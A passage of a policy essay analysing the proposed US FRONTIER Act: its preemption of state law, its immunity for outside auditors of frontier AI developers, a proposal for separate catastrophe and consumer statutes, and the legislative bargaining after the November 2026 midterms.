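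The employer's argument should fail, because a notice about a hiring decision has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The employer would win only if a court read the three subjects as loosely as it read "developer". The state lawmakers' warning fits the June draft better, which covered the development of AI models in general. Under that draft, a state duty to test a hiring program for bias before release might have counted as regulation of development.

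Even a weak preemption argument can help a defendant with money, because the applicant may settle for less or give up if she has to spend a year litigating it. A sentence confirming that section 9 does not affect claims for injury or discrimination would leave companies less to argue about.

### Immunity for the auditors

Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act would override one part of ordinary liability law. It would give the outside organisations that assess the largest developers immunity from lawsuits under federal and state law over losses from a catastrophic risk of a model they had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, and the person suing would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

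Suppose an auditor carelessly approves weak safeguards, and the model then carries out a cyberattack that costs hospitals and businesses $2 billion. The victims can still sue the developer, because the immunity does not cover it, but they cannot sue the auditor. A business that lost only money could not sue the auditor even if it proved the auditor had lied, because the exception to the immunity covers only death and physical injury.

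The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the federal statute that protects makers of pandemic countermeasures such as Covid vaccines. The reasoning is probably similar: few organisations would do the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. But compulsory insurance or a limit on damages could address that problem while still letting victims sue. The savings clauses don't help victims, because those clauses limit only section 9.

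This is a small but clear case of frontier-AI law weakening ordinary liability. Congress would create the auditors to manage catastrophic risk but remove the legal claims that might keep them careful.

### One statute for catastrophe, another for consumers

In *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, Carl Schonander and Mark MacCarthy (2026) recommend two separate laws. One would cover frontier models and catastrophic risk, along the lines of the Obernolte–Trahan draft. The other would cover a wide range of consumer harms and could follow the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill by Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Yvette Clarke. That bill would require companies that use AI to assess its effects on consumers and try to remove or reduce the harmful ones, and the FTC would enforce it.

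They also want Congress to state plainly that AI companies are responsible for their products. They cite Section 230, the 1996 liability shield for online platforms, as a warning. They say it helped create the modern internet but also let platforms become sources of disinformation and of risks to children's mental health.

Their plan usefully distinguishes the law that the rejected applicant in Denver needs, which must cover employers that use small models, from a duty to guard against biological weapons, which makes sense only for a few developers. Writing the laws separately would let legislators vote for either one without accepting the compromises in the other.

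Separate bills can still compete for time. The FRONTIER Act's main committee, House Energy and Commerce, also writes consumer protection law. If Congress passed the catastrophe statute first, members might feel they had dealt with AI and let the consumer bill die. Schonander and MacCarthy want Congress to advance both immediately, but they propose no way to ensure this. Congress could reduce the risk by delaying any preemption until the consumer statute is also in force.

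### The Congress elected in November 2026

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. The midterm elections changed the bargaining. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate.

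On 19 November Trahan proposed making the bill a floor rather than a ceiling, so that it would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal one. Her new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. By the end of the month, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and Trahan had not released the full text.

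A federal floor might not preserve California's SB 53. If judges compared the two laws as a whole, the federal one might well be more protective and would then displace California's. If they compared them duty by duty, California could keep any stricter rules. Trahan's bill would have to specify which comparison applies and who makes it. The effect on future laws is clearer, because states could respond to a new danger without waiting for Congress.

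Schruers says the industry wants a harmonised national approach, and that preemption for its own sake is not really an objective. A federal floor would give companies less harmony than a ceiling, so they would have less reason to accept the duties that come with it. At the same panel on 1 December, Butler said Congress should match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts. Fiefia wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and the states to keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. His division resembles the one already in section 9, though he plans to reintroduce his own frontier bill in Utah.

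The Democratic majorities are too small to settle the matter alone. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republican votes. If every member voted, overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, which is at least 11 more senators and about 31 more representatives than the Democrats have. Passing a law will therefore probably require a compromise with Republicans or the White House, which again makes preemption something to trade.

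Members are preparing bills on both kinds of harm. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the new majorities will probably press for laws on frontier safety, cybersecurity, workers and civil rights. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will enter the House in January, and his agenda includes federal safety requirements and whistleblower protection. If the final compromise gives up state liability or civil rights law in exchange for such requirements, that will be the first clear example of the bargain channel. If it gives up only state frontier-AI laws (SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois), states will keep most of their ordinary law.
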